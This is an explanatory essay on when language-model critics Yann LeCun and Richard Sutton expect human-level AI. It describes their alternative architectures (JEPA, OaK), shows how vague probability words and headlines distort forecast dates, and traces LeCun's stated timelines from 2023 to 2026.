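# When Critics of Language Models Expect Human-Level AI, and What Their Dates Imply for Risk

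## The critics and the systems they want to build

Human-level AI is AI that matches people across the range of what they can do. Much of the AI industry hopes to reach it through language models, which are neural networks trained mainly to predict text, and the assistants and agents built on them. Some well-known researchers think language models alone will not lead to human-level AI. Here, a critic is anyone who holds this view, whether or not they also think AI is dangerous.

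Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton are perhaps the best known of these critics. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and now chairs a start-up, AMI Labs. Sutton won the 2024 award for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. He teaches at the University of Alberta, and in July 2026 he announced a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Each company exists to build the architecture its founder proposes in place of language models.

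LeCun and Sutton are both harsh critics of the language-model approach. In 2025 LeCun said that reaching human-level AI by scaling up language models is "just not going to happen" (transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*). In *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that Sutton sees language models as a dead end. Yet LeCun told a Google executive in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026) that he has "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain. Sutton said in a July 2026 talk that human-level AI might be 5, 10 or even 20 years away, according to a Chinese news report, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026). So a researcher can call language models a dead end and still expect human-level AI within a decade or two. How the two beliefs fit together depends on what the critics object to and what they would build instead.

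### How a language model works

Training begins with a very large body of text, which developers cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In gradient descent, the training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that makes the actual next token more probable. Backpropagation is the procedure that works out these directions. After trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. A finite vocabulary helps because the network can assign a probability to each possible next word, even though nobody can say for certain which one will follow.

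Developers then adjust the network further by training it to imitate expert answers and to produce outputs that people rate highly. Where a computer can check the result, as with programs and mathematical proofs, the computer does the rating. After release, the weights normally stay fixed. To answer a question, the system computes probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. An agent runs the same loop, but some of its tokens are commands, which other software carries out, adding the results to the text. Any information the system gains about a user is held in this text, called the context, and not in the weights.

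### What LeCun and Sutton object to

LeCun argues that text conveys little about the physical world, and that predicting the next word is not planning. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) compared the text a language model trains on with what a child sees. A typical model trains on some 30 trillion tokens, or 9 × 10¹³ bytes, which a person would need 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at two million bytes a second the optic nerves have delivered slightly more data in that time, 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes. This is his explanation for why AI systems can pass the bar exam but cannot clear a dinner table, while a teenager learns to drive in 20 hours of practice. He also argues that an agent built on a language model goes straight from a situation to an action, without working out what the action would lead to. To plan, an agent needs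 a world model, which is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, in particular after an action. The agent can then compare the predicted results of several actions before it takes any.

The byte count is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of what the eye sends in one second repeats what it sent the second before, and children born blind grow up intelligent without any of it. LeCun himself limits the charge about planning to what he calls a pure language model. Some current systems generate many candidate answers and use another network to pick the best, and he grants that this is search, though in a "very primitive form". His remaining objection is that these systems search over strings of tokens, when he thinks they should search over abstract representations of the situation. Language models' successes at long tasks count against the broad claim that they cannot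 plan, but do not settle this narrower objection.

Sutton thinks learning is what an animal does when it acts, sees what happens, and changes in response. A language model, he told Patel, learns from records of what people said, so it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He argues that it also has no goal in the outside world, and that without one, nothing makes one output right and another wrong. Its weights stop changing once training ends, so a surprising reply from a user doesn't change the network. Sutton and Javed think this is a fatal flaw because of what they call the big world hypothesis, which they explained in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. The hypothesis is that the world is so much larger than any mind in it that nobody can teach a system in advance everything it will need, so it has to learn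 the particulars of its own job as it goes. Researchers call this continual learning, which means learning while in use without erasing what was learned before.

Patel objected that a model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton conceded this for mathematics, where the rules are known, but held that the empirical world is different because an agent must discover the consequences of its actions there. So "no goal" describes the text-prediction stage of training much better than the reinforcement learning that developers add afterwards. The point about fixed weights also has exceptions. Javed mentioned Cursor, a code editor whose autocomplete model does update its weights from use, though each update pools data from thousands of users. The objection still has a real technical basis, because updating a whole network on a single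 person's stream of examples damages what it learned earlier, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

Patel also asked why an agent could not start from a language model and then learn from experience. Sutton sees no reason in principle why this must fail, but he answered that in past cases researchers who began with human knowledge got locked into it, and methods that relied on experience and computation overtook them. He made the same argument in his 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. Because the argument generalizes from the history of the field, one could accept every fact in it and still think that this time will be different.

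### LeCun's design: predict, then search

LeCun had worked on predicting video for at least ten years before text prediction took off, hoping that a network able to predict what happens next in a film would have to understand how the world works. Video proved much harder than text. There is no finite list of possible next frames to assign probabilities to, and nobody could predict how leaves would move in the wind or how ripples would form on a pond. A network that must fill in every pixel tends to average over the possibilities and produce a blur. In a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract representation of what comes next instead of its pixels and leaves out the remaining detail.

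Take two pieces of data, x and y: say, a clip of a car nearing a fork in the road, and the clip that follows. An encoder network, Enc, turns each into a list of numbers. A predictor network, Pred, computes the second list from the first, with the help of a small extra variable z for whatever the first clip leaves open, here left or right. The error is

D(Enc(y), Pred(Enc(x), z)),

where D measures the distance between the actual representation and the predicted one. Gradient descent lowers this error. Left at that, though, the scheme has a loophole. If the encoder puts out the same numbers for every input, prediction becomes perfect and worthless, which LeCun calls collapse. Training therefore also pushes the representations to carry as much information as possible about their inputs, and keeps the information in z to a minimum so that the answer cannot slip in that way. One method, VICReg,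 forces each number in the list to vary from example to example and to be uncorrelated with the others. What survives is information that is both substantial and predictable, such as the car's position and speed. The texture of the sidewalk drops out.

For planning, the predictor takes an action as a further input, and the agent goes through a cycle:

1. Encode the current observation as a state, s₀.
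2. Propose a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, and predict where it leads, one step at a time: sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ).
3. Score each predicted state with a cost function C, which is low in states that meet the objective, and add up the scores: F = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + …
4. Change the actions so as to lower F, and return to step 2 until no better sequence turns up.
5. Carry out the first action, observe the result, and begin again.

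The whole chain from actions to cost is differentiable, so in step 4 the agent can also use gradients, which measure how a small change in each action would change the total cost. Control engineers have used this kind of planning, called model-predictive control, for decades. In LeCun's version, the system learns the world model and part of the cost function from data. The designers fix the rest of the cost function, which contains the agent's basic drives. Because planning is slow, the agent can also train a fast reactive network to copy its plans, so that it can act without planning each time.

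LeCun proposes a stack of JEPAs for planning, in which the higher levels predict further ahead in less detail and pass subgoals down. Someone travelling from a New York office to Paris, for example, has to get to the airport, which means finding a taxi, which means going down to the street. Nobody plans the whole trip muscle by muscle. In 2022 LeCun left open how a system could learn to break a task into subgoals, and he called the configurator, the module responsible for doing so, the "most mysterious" part of the proposal. In the April 2026 lecture he still presented the complete architecture as a long-term vision, though by then his colleagues had used single-level versions to plan the movements of robots.

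### Sutton's design: an agent that sets its own problems

Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022), in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, laid out a programme for the following five to ten years. At every moment, their agent receives an observation and a numerical reward and sends out an action. Its task is to maximise total reward over time, with no training phase or prepared data. Its four parts are perception, which condenses past experience into a state; policies, which map states to actions; value functions, which estimate how much reward lies ahead; and a transition model, Sutton's term for a world model, which predicts the state and reward that will follow an action. The value functions deal with delayed rewards. When a chess player takes a piece, for example, the estimated chance of winning goes up, and that rise reinforces the move before the game is won.

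The plan has twelve steps:

| Steps | What the researchers are to work out |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Learning from an endless stream of examples, at first with given features, then with features that the learner finds |
| 3–6 | The same for predictions over time, for choosing actions, and for problems that never end |
| 7–9 | Planning, with a first full prototype that looks one time step ahead |
| 10 | Skills, and predictions of what each skill leads to |
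| 11 | OaK, in which the agent keeps revising all of these |
| 12 | An agent that amplifies the intelligence of a person or another agent |

Sutton and colleagues call the plan provisional and say its last steps are the least concrete. They warn that the prototype in step 8 may be "not all that impressive".

OaK stands for Options and Knowledge. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of a talk by Sutton, lists five stages by which the agent builds up its abstractions without a programmer deciding what is worth learning. Suppose the agent is a robot in an office building. First it constructs features, which are quantities computed from its experience, and one of them is high whenever the robot is at the lift. It then sets itself the subtask of attaining that feature, while still counting the ordinary reward it gains or loses along the way. From experience it learns a skill for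 the subtask, which Sutton calls an option, consisting of a policy for acting and a rule for when to stop. Next it learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will end up, and with how much reward, if it starts the option from its current position. Finally it plans with such models, so that one step of a plan can be "go to the lift" instead of a thousand motor commands. Throughout, the agent assesses how useful each element is. If an option's model never helps in planning, the agent deletes the option along with its subtask and tries a new feature.

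All this presupposes a network that can go on learning, and here Sutton changes the learning rule itself. In the simplest case, step 1 of the plan, the output y is a weighted sum of inputs, and after each example every weight changes by

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ (y* − y) xᵢ,

where y* is the correct output, xᵢ the input belonging to that weight and αᵢ the step size. Conventional methods often use one step size for the whole network, which an expert sets by hand. Sutton wants a separate one for each weight, and wants the system to learn them. Most weights would then have tiny step sizes, so a new example would alter the network only where change is useful. He combines this with an algorithm called continual backprop. A network starts with random weights, and ordinary training gradually uses up that initial variety. Continual backprop keeps adding a few new units with random weights, and gradient learning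 then tests which of them are any good. With both in place, Sutton told Sequoia Capital, forgetting is "totally curable". That is a forecast for now. He hopes to put the pieces together in the next couple of years, and he conceded in his July talk, as 胡 reported, that he cannot yet build OaK.

### How far the disagreement goes

LeCun and Sutton both still want to use neural networks and train them in the usual way, with gradients. LeCun made every module of his architecture differentiable so that gradients could pass through all of it. Sutton keeps gradient learning but adds new units that are randomly generated and tested, because he says gradients alone are slow and can't make a network more complex. Both reject fitting a network to human text, freezing it, and expecting the rest of intelligence to follow. Sutton still calls language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" and puts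 fluent language at 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence. It is hard to see how anyone could derive such a figure, but it makes his attitude clear. Javed thinks that a new foundation model, the large general-purpose network underneath a product, could learn continually if developers trained it from scratch with the Oak Lab algorithms. If he is right, language models and successor designs differ less sharply than the slogans suggest.

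LeCun and Sutton also agree on much of the remedy. Both want an agent that predicts the results of its actions in abstract terms and plans with those predictions, and both say that a world model should not be a detailed simulator. They disagree about where the knowledge should come from. LeCun wants machines to learn mostly by watching, since trial and error in the real world is expensive and dangerous, and in 2026 he advised colleagues to abandon reinforcement learning except to make corrections when a plan goes wrong. Sutton's design uses reinforcement learning throughout. He told Sequoia Capital that no system in the field yet learns a model and then plans with it. LeCun's robots are a counterexample, unless one adds Javed's proviso that the system must have discovered its own abstractions. LeCun and Sutton are therefore forecasting the success of different machines when they forecast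 human-level AI, and one of them could be right even if the other's design fails.

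## What a stated date refers to, and how sure the speaker is

Even when two critics have the same machine in mind, their dates may not be comparable. One may be giving a date for a laboratory result and the other for human-level AI, or one may mean an even chance and the other a small one. Before weighing a forecast, it helps to write down its milestone, date or range, probability, condition and source.

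Take an invented case. In December 2026 a critic tells an interviewer, "If our prototype works, we could quite possibly have human-level AI within ten years." A newspaper prints this as "Scientist predicts AGI by 2036". The record should look like this:

| Part | What to write down | Entry for the invented forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | The event, in the speaker's own words | "human-level AI" |
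| Date or range | Calendar years, counted from the day of speaking | By the end of 2036 |
| Probability | A number, or the exact words if the speaker gave none | "could quite possibly" |
| Condition | Whatever has to happen first | The prototype works |
| Source | Own text, recording, translation or press paraphrase | Recording of an interview |

The headline writer kept the date, dropped the probability and the condition, and replaced the speaker's term for the milestone. Calendar years matter because the end date of "within ten years" depends on when the phrase was said. A journalist who repeats it in 2028 moves the forecast to 2038, though the critic has said nothing new.

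### Which event the speaker dated

At least six different events can end up in the press as "the date for AGI":

- **Language models fall out of use.** Developers build new systems on something else. A cheaper or more reliable method could bring this about while still being far below human level.
- **A new method works at small scale.** A robot plans with a world model it has learned, for instance, or a network goes on learning through a long test without forgetting.
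- **Scientists understand intelligence.** Sutton has dated this one. A theory could come years before a machine that uses it, or after one.
- **Animal-level AI.** A machine copes with the physical world about as well as a cat or a dog.
- **Human-level AI.** This is what many people mean by "AGI".
- **Superintelligence.** A machine far exceeds people across the range of what they can do.

Some statements are about the method for reaching human-level AI and give no date, such as LeCun's claim that training language models will never lead to it. Fortune (2026) reported that claim in January, in an article that also gave the estimate of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, that human-level AGI was "five to 10 years" away. Because LeCun was ruling out a method and Hassabis was estimating when human-level AI would arrive, they would both be right if a successor to language models reached human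 level in 2034.

LeCun rejects the term "AGI". "I hate that term," he said in a talk reported by Columbia Engineering, explaining that human intelligence is highly specialized. He argued that people think their intelligence is general because they don't notice the problems they can't imagine. On a podcast, he called general intelligence "complete BS", according to The Decoder, a technology news site, and Hassabis replied that he was "just plain incorrect". On the same podcast, LeCun also said that the term really refers to human-level intelligence, which he does expect machines to reach. Because he objects to the word "general", he can give a date for human-level AI without contradicting himself.

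A headline can still attach LeCun's date to the wrong thing. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun says he expects AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years"* puts his forecast in terms of AGI, a term he rejects, and the article mentions only further down that he expects cat-like or dog-like intelligence first. This does little harm if readers take "AGI" to mean human-level AI, but if they take it to mean a mind that can solve any problem, they will attach his date to something he thinks cannot exist. He has since co-written a paper that proposes a different target, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. A date for that target would need a separate entry.

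Translation can change how probable a forecast sounds, as well as which milestone it refers to. In *Lost in translation?*, Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) gave British and Chinese students the probability phrases from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), each group in its own language. The IPCC uses "likely" for chances above 66 percent, but the Chinese students' median estimate for the Chinese term was 50 percent, as was the median among visitors to a park in Jinan in a second study. The official Chinese report also translated "unlikely" with a word that means "impossible", which 51 percent of the Chinese students took to mean a probability of zero. Sutton's July 2026 talk is known here through a Chinese news report, so the years in it are safer evidence than how confident the wording sounds.

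### How people read "possibly" and "likely"

Critics seldom give a number for their confidence, and the same words can mean very different probabilities to different people. Collins recounts an example in *Words of estimative probability*. In 1951, Sherman Kent, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency, found that his colleagues had agreed on the phrase "serious possibility" for an intelligence estimate but meant anything from 20 to 80 percent by it.

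Later surveys found a similar spread. Mauboussin and Mauboussin asked 1,700 members of the public to put probabilities on 23 words and phrases in random order. Most answers for a "real possibility" fell between about 20 and 80 percent, they reported in *If You Say Something Is “Likely,” How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018), which The Youth Times republished. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski ran a larger online quiz, which he described in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. Participants rated 19 phrases from 0 to 100 percent, again in random order. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, worked out the figures for all 5,174 of them:

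| Phrase | Median answer | Middle 80 percent of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |
| Could happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| About even | 50% | 50–50% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 75–95% |

The participants chose to take part, and most were native English speakers from Britain or the United States, many of them highly educated. A more typical public might well disagree more. "Realistic possibility" produced the widest spread of all 19 phrases, even though British intelligence analysts officially define it as 40 to 50 percent, according to Kucharski. The median answer was 60 percent, which is above that range.

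Averages hide how much people differ in what they mean by probability words. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected the average readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies and found that most averages differed only modestly between studies. They singled out "possible" as an exception because it had distinctly different meanings for different people. Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, pooled 21 articles and found averages of 50 percent for "perhaps" and 62 percent for "reasonably possible". These averages don't help much in interpreting one speaker, who may mean a much higher or lower probability.

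"Quite possibly" was not among Kucharski's 19 phrases or the 35 that Vogel and colleagues pooled, so its range has to be estimated from similar phrases. "Quite" probably raises the reading a little. Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, found average readings of 79 percent for "quite likely" and 11 percent for "quite unlikely" among 188 people, so "quite" did not move either phrase closer to 50 percent. But "possible" is much vaguer than "likely". The figures for "realistic possibility" are probably the best substitute, and they would put "quite possibly" anywhere from about 25 to 80 percent. A critic who uses the phrase might therefore think the event will probably not happen, or might be surprised if it didn't.

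Even experts in a subject differ on what "likely" means. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 percent or less, and one took "triggering is likely" to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. One suggested reason is that forecasters consider even a 10 percent chance of an avalanche high. A researcher who thinks most new architectures fail could use "likely" in the same way.

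Putting a number next to a probability word helps readers understand it as intended. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested this with 924 people in *Verbal probabilities*. Readers' interpretations matched the intended meaning 66 percent of the time with the number beside the phrase and 32 percent without it.

### When "possible" means the best case

In all these studies, people turned a word into a number. Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, instead asked which outcome a word brings to mind. They showed 50 people charts of outcomes, including one of laptop batteries that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, with most near the middle, and had them complete sentences such as "It is possible that the battery will last … hours". Across three such charts, 73 to 77 percent of participants chose the largest value. In the battery charts this group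 of researchers used, only 5 to 10 percent of batteries lasted that long. Yet when Juanchich and colleagues had asked 43 students what probability a speaker has in mind with "possible", the average answer was 53 percent.

A speaker can use "possible" for the extreme end of a range while a listener takes it to mean an even chance. "Can" has the same effect. *Can > Will* (Teigen and Filkuková, 2013) reports that people use "can" for extreme outcomes yet believe those outcomes are probable. For a research programme, the extreme worth mentioning is presumably the earliest date. A critic who says that human-level AI is possible by 2036 may therefore mean that 2036 is about the earliest it could come, and a listener may record 2036 as the median. The experiments used batteries, diets and shrinking jeans, so the size of the effect may differ for technology forecasts, but I know of no reason for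 it to disappear.

Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *What is a "likely" amount?*, found that people call the most typical value of a quantity "likely" even when its probability is low. So a speaker who calls 2035 a "likely" date may mean that it is the single most probable year. If the speaker also thinks a long delay is possible, their median date can be years later.

Ranges and limits are also easy to misread. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, describes an experiment in which software developers estimated how long tasks would take and gave equally wide ranges whether the researchers asked for 90, 75 or 50 percent confidence. Someone who says "five to ten years" may therefore see a 10 percent chance of a date outside that range, or a 50 percent chance. Teigen also argues that listeners who hear "at least 1.5 degrees" of warming expect a figure not far above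 1.5, since a speaker with a much larger one in mind would have said so. By the same logic, listeners can easily take "clearly not in the next five years" to mean "in six or seven", when the speaker has only ruled out the first five.

### From two probabilities to a curve

If a speaker does give numbers, two of them are enough for a rough curve. Let p₁ be the probability that the milestone arrives by year a, and p₂ the probability that it arrives by a later year b. The chance of still waiting is 1 − p₁ at the end of year a and 1 − p₂ at the end of year b. Now assume that the yearly chance, h, is the same throughout the years between. Each year then multiplies the chance of still waiting by 1 − h, so that

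(1 − p₁)(1 − h)ᵇ⁻ᵃ = 1 − p₂,

and therefore

h = 1 − ((1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁))^(1/(b − a)).

Suppose the interviewer presses the invented critic for numbers. The critic gives the prototype a 30 percent chance of working. If it works, there is an even chance of human-level AI by the end of 2036, and if it fails, there is no chance by then. The probability for 2036 is thus 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 percent. By the end of 2046, counting every route, the critic puts it at 50 percent. Between those years

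h = 1 − (0.50/0.85)^(1/10) ≈ 0.052,

or about 5.2 percent a year. For the decade before, p₁ is zero at the end of 2026 and p₂ is 15 percent, which gives 1.6 percent a year.

The jump from 1.6 to 5.2 percent in 2037 is an artefact of the two years the interviewer asked about, and a real opinion would presumably rise more smoothly. The formula also requires both probabilities to refer to the same milestone and to include the chance that the condition fails, so the 50 percent for a working prototype could not be used directly.

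The same arithmetic shows how much vague wording matters. If "quite possibly within ten years" means 25 percent, the yearly chance is 2.8 percent. If it means 80 percent, the yearly chance is 14.9 percent, about five times as high.

### Reading a best-case date as a median

A median date is the date by which the speaker thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. A best-case date is the date that holds if the work goes well, as when LeCun attached the words "if everything goes great" to one of his. The invented critic's best-case date is 2036 and the median date is 2046. A reader who takes the headline's 2036 for the median, and carries the resulting yearly chance of 6.7 percent forward, gets a very different curve:

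| By the end of | From the critic's own numbers | With 2036 misread as the median |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 8% | 29% |
| 2036 | 15% | 50% |
| 2041 | 35% | 65% |
| 2046 | 50% | 75% |

The error comes from dropping the condition, and it is largest in the early years, when it more than triples the probability. A condition can be much less likely to be met than it sounds. If a plan has five parts that succeed or fail independently, and each has an 80 percent chance of working on time, the chance that all five do is only 33 percent. The chance is higher if the parts tend to succeed together, for example because they rest on the same idea.

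When a critic has given only a best-case date, the entry for the median should stay blank. The median is presumably later, but it could be two years later or thirty.

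## LeCun's dates, from 2023 to 2026

Between December 2023 and October 2026, LeCun spoke about the arrival of human-level AI at least ten times. He said fairly consistently that it could come within about ten years if the research goes very well, but that he expects it to take longer. Other people's reports and summaries of his forecast range from three years to several decades. Some online trackers of AI forecasts list him at "50+ years", which conflicts with what he has said.

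### 2023 and 2024

In late 2023, at an event for the tenth anniversary of Meta's AI research lab, LeCun disagreed with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who had said that AI would be "fairly competitive" with people in less than five years. A CNBC reporter wrote that LeCun thought current systems were "decades away" from common sense and a semblance of sentience (reposted by Newsio, 2023). LeCun gave his own figure on LinkedIn, where he explained that "not any time soon" meant "clearly not in the next 5 years", according to DailyAI's *Meta’s AI chief Yann LeCun argues that AGI is far from imminent* (2023). So he ruled out human-level AI before December 2028 and left open how long after that it would come.

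He went further in March 2024, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked why he thought human-level AI was not coming soon. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he said researchers would have to build systems that learn from video how the world works, remember, reason, and plan at several levels of detail, and then combine these abilities in one system as adaptable as the human brain. He said this would take "at least a decade and probably much more" because there are problems that nobody has run into yet. Taken literally, that rules out human-level AI before March 2034.

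LeCun also told Fridman that human-level AI is "not going to be an event". Abilities will arrive one at a time, so a date for human-level AI is a date for the last of them. That date is later than the date of any single breakthrough and harder to pin down afterwards. He thought computers might need a couple of decades to match the brain's computing power. But when Fridman asked whether human-level AI would need new hardware, he said only that making it ubiquitous would. He was 63 at the time and hoped to succeed before he had to retire, so he was almost certainly thinking of less than 50 years.

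In an October 2024 talk at the Hudson Forum, LeCun gave separate estimates for his proposed architecture and for human-level AI. *Meta’s AI chief says world models are key to ‘human-level AI’* (2024), a TechCrunch report on the talk, quotes him as saying it would be "years before we can get everything here to work, if not a decade", where "everything here" meant the parts of the architecture. Later in the talk, he said human-level AI itself could be "years to decades" away. TechCrunch's headline summarized this as "it might be 10 years out".

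A month later, on a podcast in November 2024, LeCun sounded much closer to the industry. He said that human-level AI would come "quite possibly within a decade", and that this was not far from the views of Hassabis and of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. But he added that five to ten years would require everything to go well, which was "almost certainly not going to happen". Summaries can lose that caveat. BestHub's *Yann LeCun Discusses AI, Self‑Supervised Learning, and the Future of AGI*, which appears to cover the same interview, with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath, reports that LeCun revised "earlier predictions of decades" to a "more aggressive" horizon of five to ten years. He had named no number of decades in 2023, and five to ten years was his best case, so the summary overstates how much his forecast shortened.

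### 2025

In 2025 LeCun mostly gave dates for the new method, and other people sometimes turned them into dates for human-level AI. At Davos in January, he predicted that a new paradigm for AI architectures would emerge "within the next three to five years", or between 2028 and 2030. He added that it might not have the limitations of current systems and might "open the door" to machines that reason and plan (World Economic Forum, *Debating Technology*, transcript). He was predicting a better kind of AI, which could still be well short of human level.

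Two months later, after LeCun spoke at an Nvidia conference, National Technology News reported the same range as a forecast for AGI. Its article, *Meta chief AI scientist claims AGI will be viable in 3-5 years*, repeats the claim in the first sentence without quotation marks. That forecast would have been far shorter than any he had made, and it would have contradicted what he said before and after it. By far the most likely explanation is that he again said three to five years for the new method and the outlet took this to mean AGI.

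LeCun gave his fullest answer in July 2025, speaking to Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic at AI for Good, a United Nations event. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He said that machines would match or surpass people in nearly all domains "possibly within the next decade". The shortest time he could imagine for "at least being on a good path" to human-level intelligence was "no less than five years". He added that it could be ten years or more, and "probably more because it's almost always harder than we think". Yet the summary at the top of the same page says he was optimistic about reaching human-level AI within 5 to 10 years.

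This answer puts a rough upper limit on his confidence. Human-level AI cannot arrive before researchers are on a good path to it, so its chance of arriving by July 2035 cannot be higher than the chance that they are on a good path by then. If "probably more" means more than ten years, he put both chances below 50 percent. He may also have slipped from talking about the good path to talking about human-level AI itself, in which case he meant that human-level AI will probably take more than ten years. The limit disappears only if he meant "more than five", which is the least natural reading because he had just said "It could be 10, it could be more".

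In November he sat on a Financial Times panel with Huang, the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Bill Dally, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him. The moderator finally asked each of them how many years away human-level AI was. In The Singju Post's transcript, LeCun answers last and says that AI could do an employee's engineering work within about five years if a recent trend continues. Bengio answers first and says that it won't be an event, that researchers may make significant progress towards a new paradigm in "the next five to ten years", and that it will take longer than people think.

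The labels on these two answers are almost certainly swapped. "Not an event" is what LeCun had told Fridman. The trend argument fits Bengio, who had said earlier in the discussion that nobody could predict the technology but the trends were clear. The speaking order supports this too. In the opening round the panellists spoke in the order Bengio, Dally, Hinton, Huang, Li, LeCun, and the final round runs in reverse if the two labels are exchanged. The Decoder also reported that Li and LeCun warned against expecting anything near human-level intelligence soon. Anyone who trusted the labels would credit LeCun with a five-year forecast that belongs to Bengio, who is much more worried about AI.

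His last long interview of the year was on a podcast in December. The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025) describes him as arguing that the hardest problem in AI is reaching the intelligence of a dog, not that of a person. If so, the date for animal-level AI matters a lot, because most of the difficult work would then be over. According to a machine-made summary of the interview, he put cat-level or dog-level AI five to ten years away on an optimistic view, and human-level AI 20 years or more away if unforeseen obstacles turn up. That would fit his other statements, but such summaries make mistakes, so the figures deserve little weight without a transcript.

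### AMI Labs

By then LeCun had a new company. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years. He later said at Davos that he left partly because Meta had decided to concentrate on language models. The company is named after "Advanced Machine Intelligence", or AMI, pronounced like the French word for "friend". In the Paris talk that Language Log transcribed, he explained that his lab at Meta used this term instead of "AGI".

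Less than a month after announcing his departure, he was in talks with investors that would value the company at about $3.5 billion before its launch, according to Fortune (2025). It was to be headquartered in Paris. LeCun became executive chairman and chose Alexandre LeBrun, founder of the health-technology start-up Nabla, as chief executive.

The company then raised $1.03 billion, or about €890 million. Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* names five joint lead investors: Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. Futurum Group's *Yann LeCun’s AMI Raises $1BN Seed Round* calls this the largest seed round (first round of outside funding) that any European company has raised. Investors valued the company at $3.5 billion before the new money and therefore about $4.5 billion after it. Nvidia,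 Samsung, Toyota Ventures and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, also took part. Many of the founding team came from Meta's AI research organization.

AMI Labs has not published a date for human-level AI or for a first product. Futurum Group reported that LeCun has indicated the first year will go into research and that meaningful products are years away. The intended customers are mostly industrial. In *AI for the Real World*, an interview with LeCun by one of the company's investors, Gamble lists process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare. LeCun's examples include running a jet engine or a chemical plant and planning treatment to control a patient's blood sugar. None of these needs human-level AI. A world model that ran a chemical plant well in 2029 would meet his January 2025 forecast and be good evidence for the method, but it would be much weaker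 evidence about when AI will reach human level.

### 2026

LeCun was back at Davos in January 2026, but *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports no date from him. He called his own approach "the next AI revolution". At the same meeting, Hassabis gave AGI a 50 percent chance within the decade and said it might need one or two more breakthroughs.

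His shortest statement of 2026 is also the hardest to interpret. At the India AI Impact Summit in February, someone asked him about superintelligence, and he replied, "Possibly not in mine." MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) paraphrases the question as whether superintelligence would arrive in the near term, but the actual wording must have been different, because "in mine" doesn't answer that question. The missing word is probably "lifetime". He was 65, and men of that age live roughly another two decades on average, so he would have been saying that superintelligence may well not exist by the mid-2040s. If the word was "career", the period is shorter. "Possibly not" also leaves a real chance that superintelligence comes sooner, and human-level AI would come before it. The remark is therefore compatible with human-level AI in the 2030s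 or 2040s and does not mean "never".

He made his clearest statement of the year on April 1, while taking questions after his lecture at Brown. He said that "at the very best", researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path towards human intelligence, "but not yet at human intelligence". Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) also gives his reason for expecting it to take longer: in 70 years, AI has always turned out harder than researchers thought. Even in his best case, then, human-level AI does not arrive before April 2031.

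The spring interviews added little to this. In May he told the news site Axios that AI researchers have a long history of being too optimistic about when machines will overtake people. Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) sums up his conclusion as human-level AI "not coming any time soon". In 2023 he had to explain on LinkedIn how many years he meant by that phrase, but this time there is no figure.

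He also kept changing his name for the goal. By April 2024 he preferred "human-level AI" to "AGI", as The Next Web's *Meta’s AI chief* (2024) reported. He later used "Advanced Machine Intelligence", and in 2026 he told Gamble that he preferred "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". In a July post he again rejected the "G" in "AGI". The newest term reflects the view that the real mark of intelligence is solving new problems without having been trained on them. It emphasizes how readily a machine learns a new task rather than which tasks it can already do, and a machine could do well on one measure and badly on the other. So far he has not attached any of his dates to the new term.

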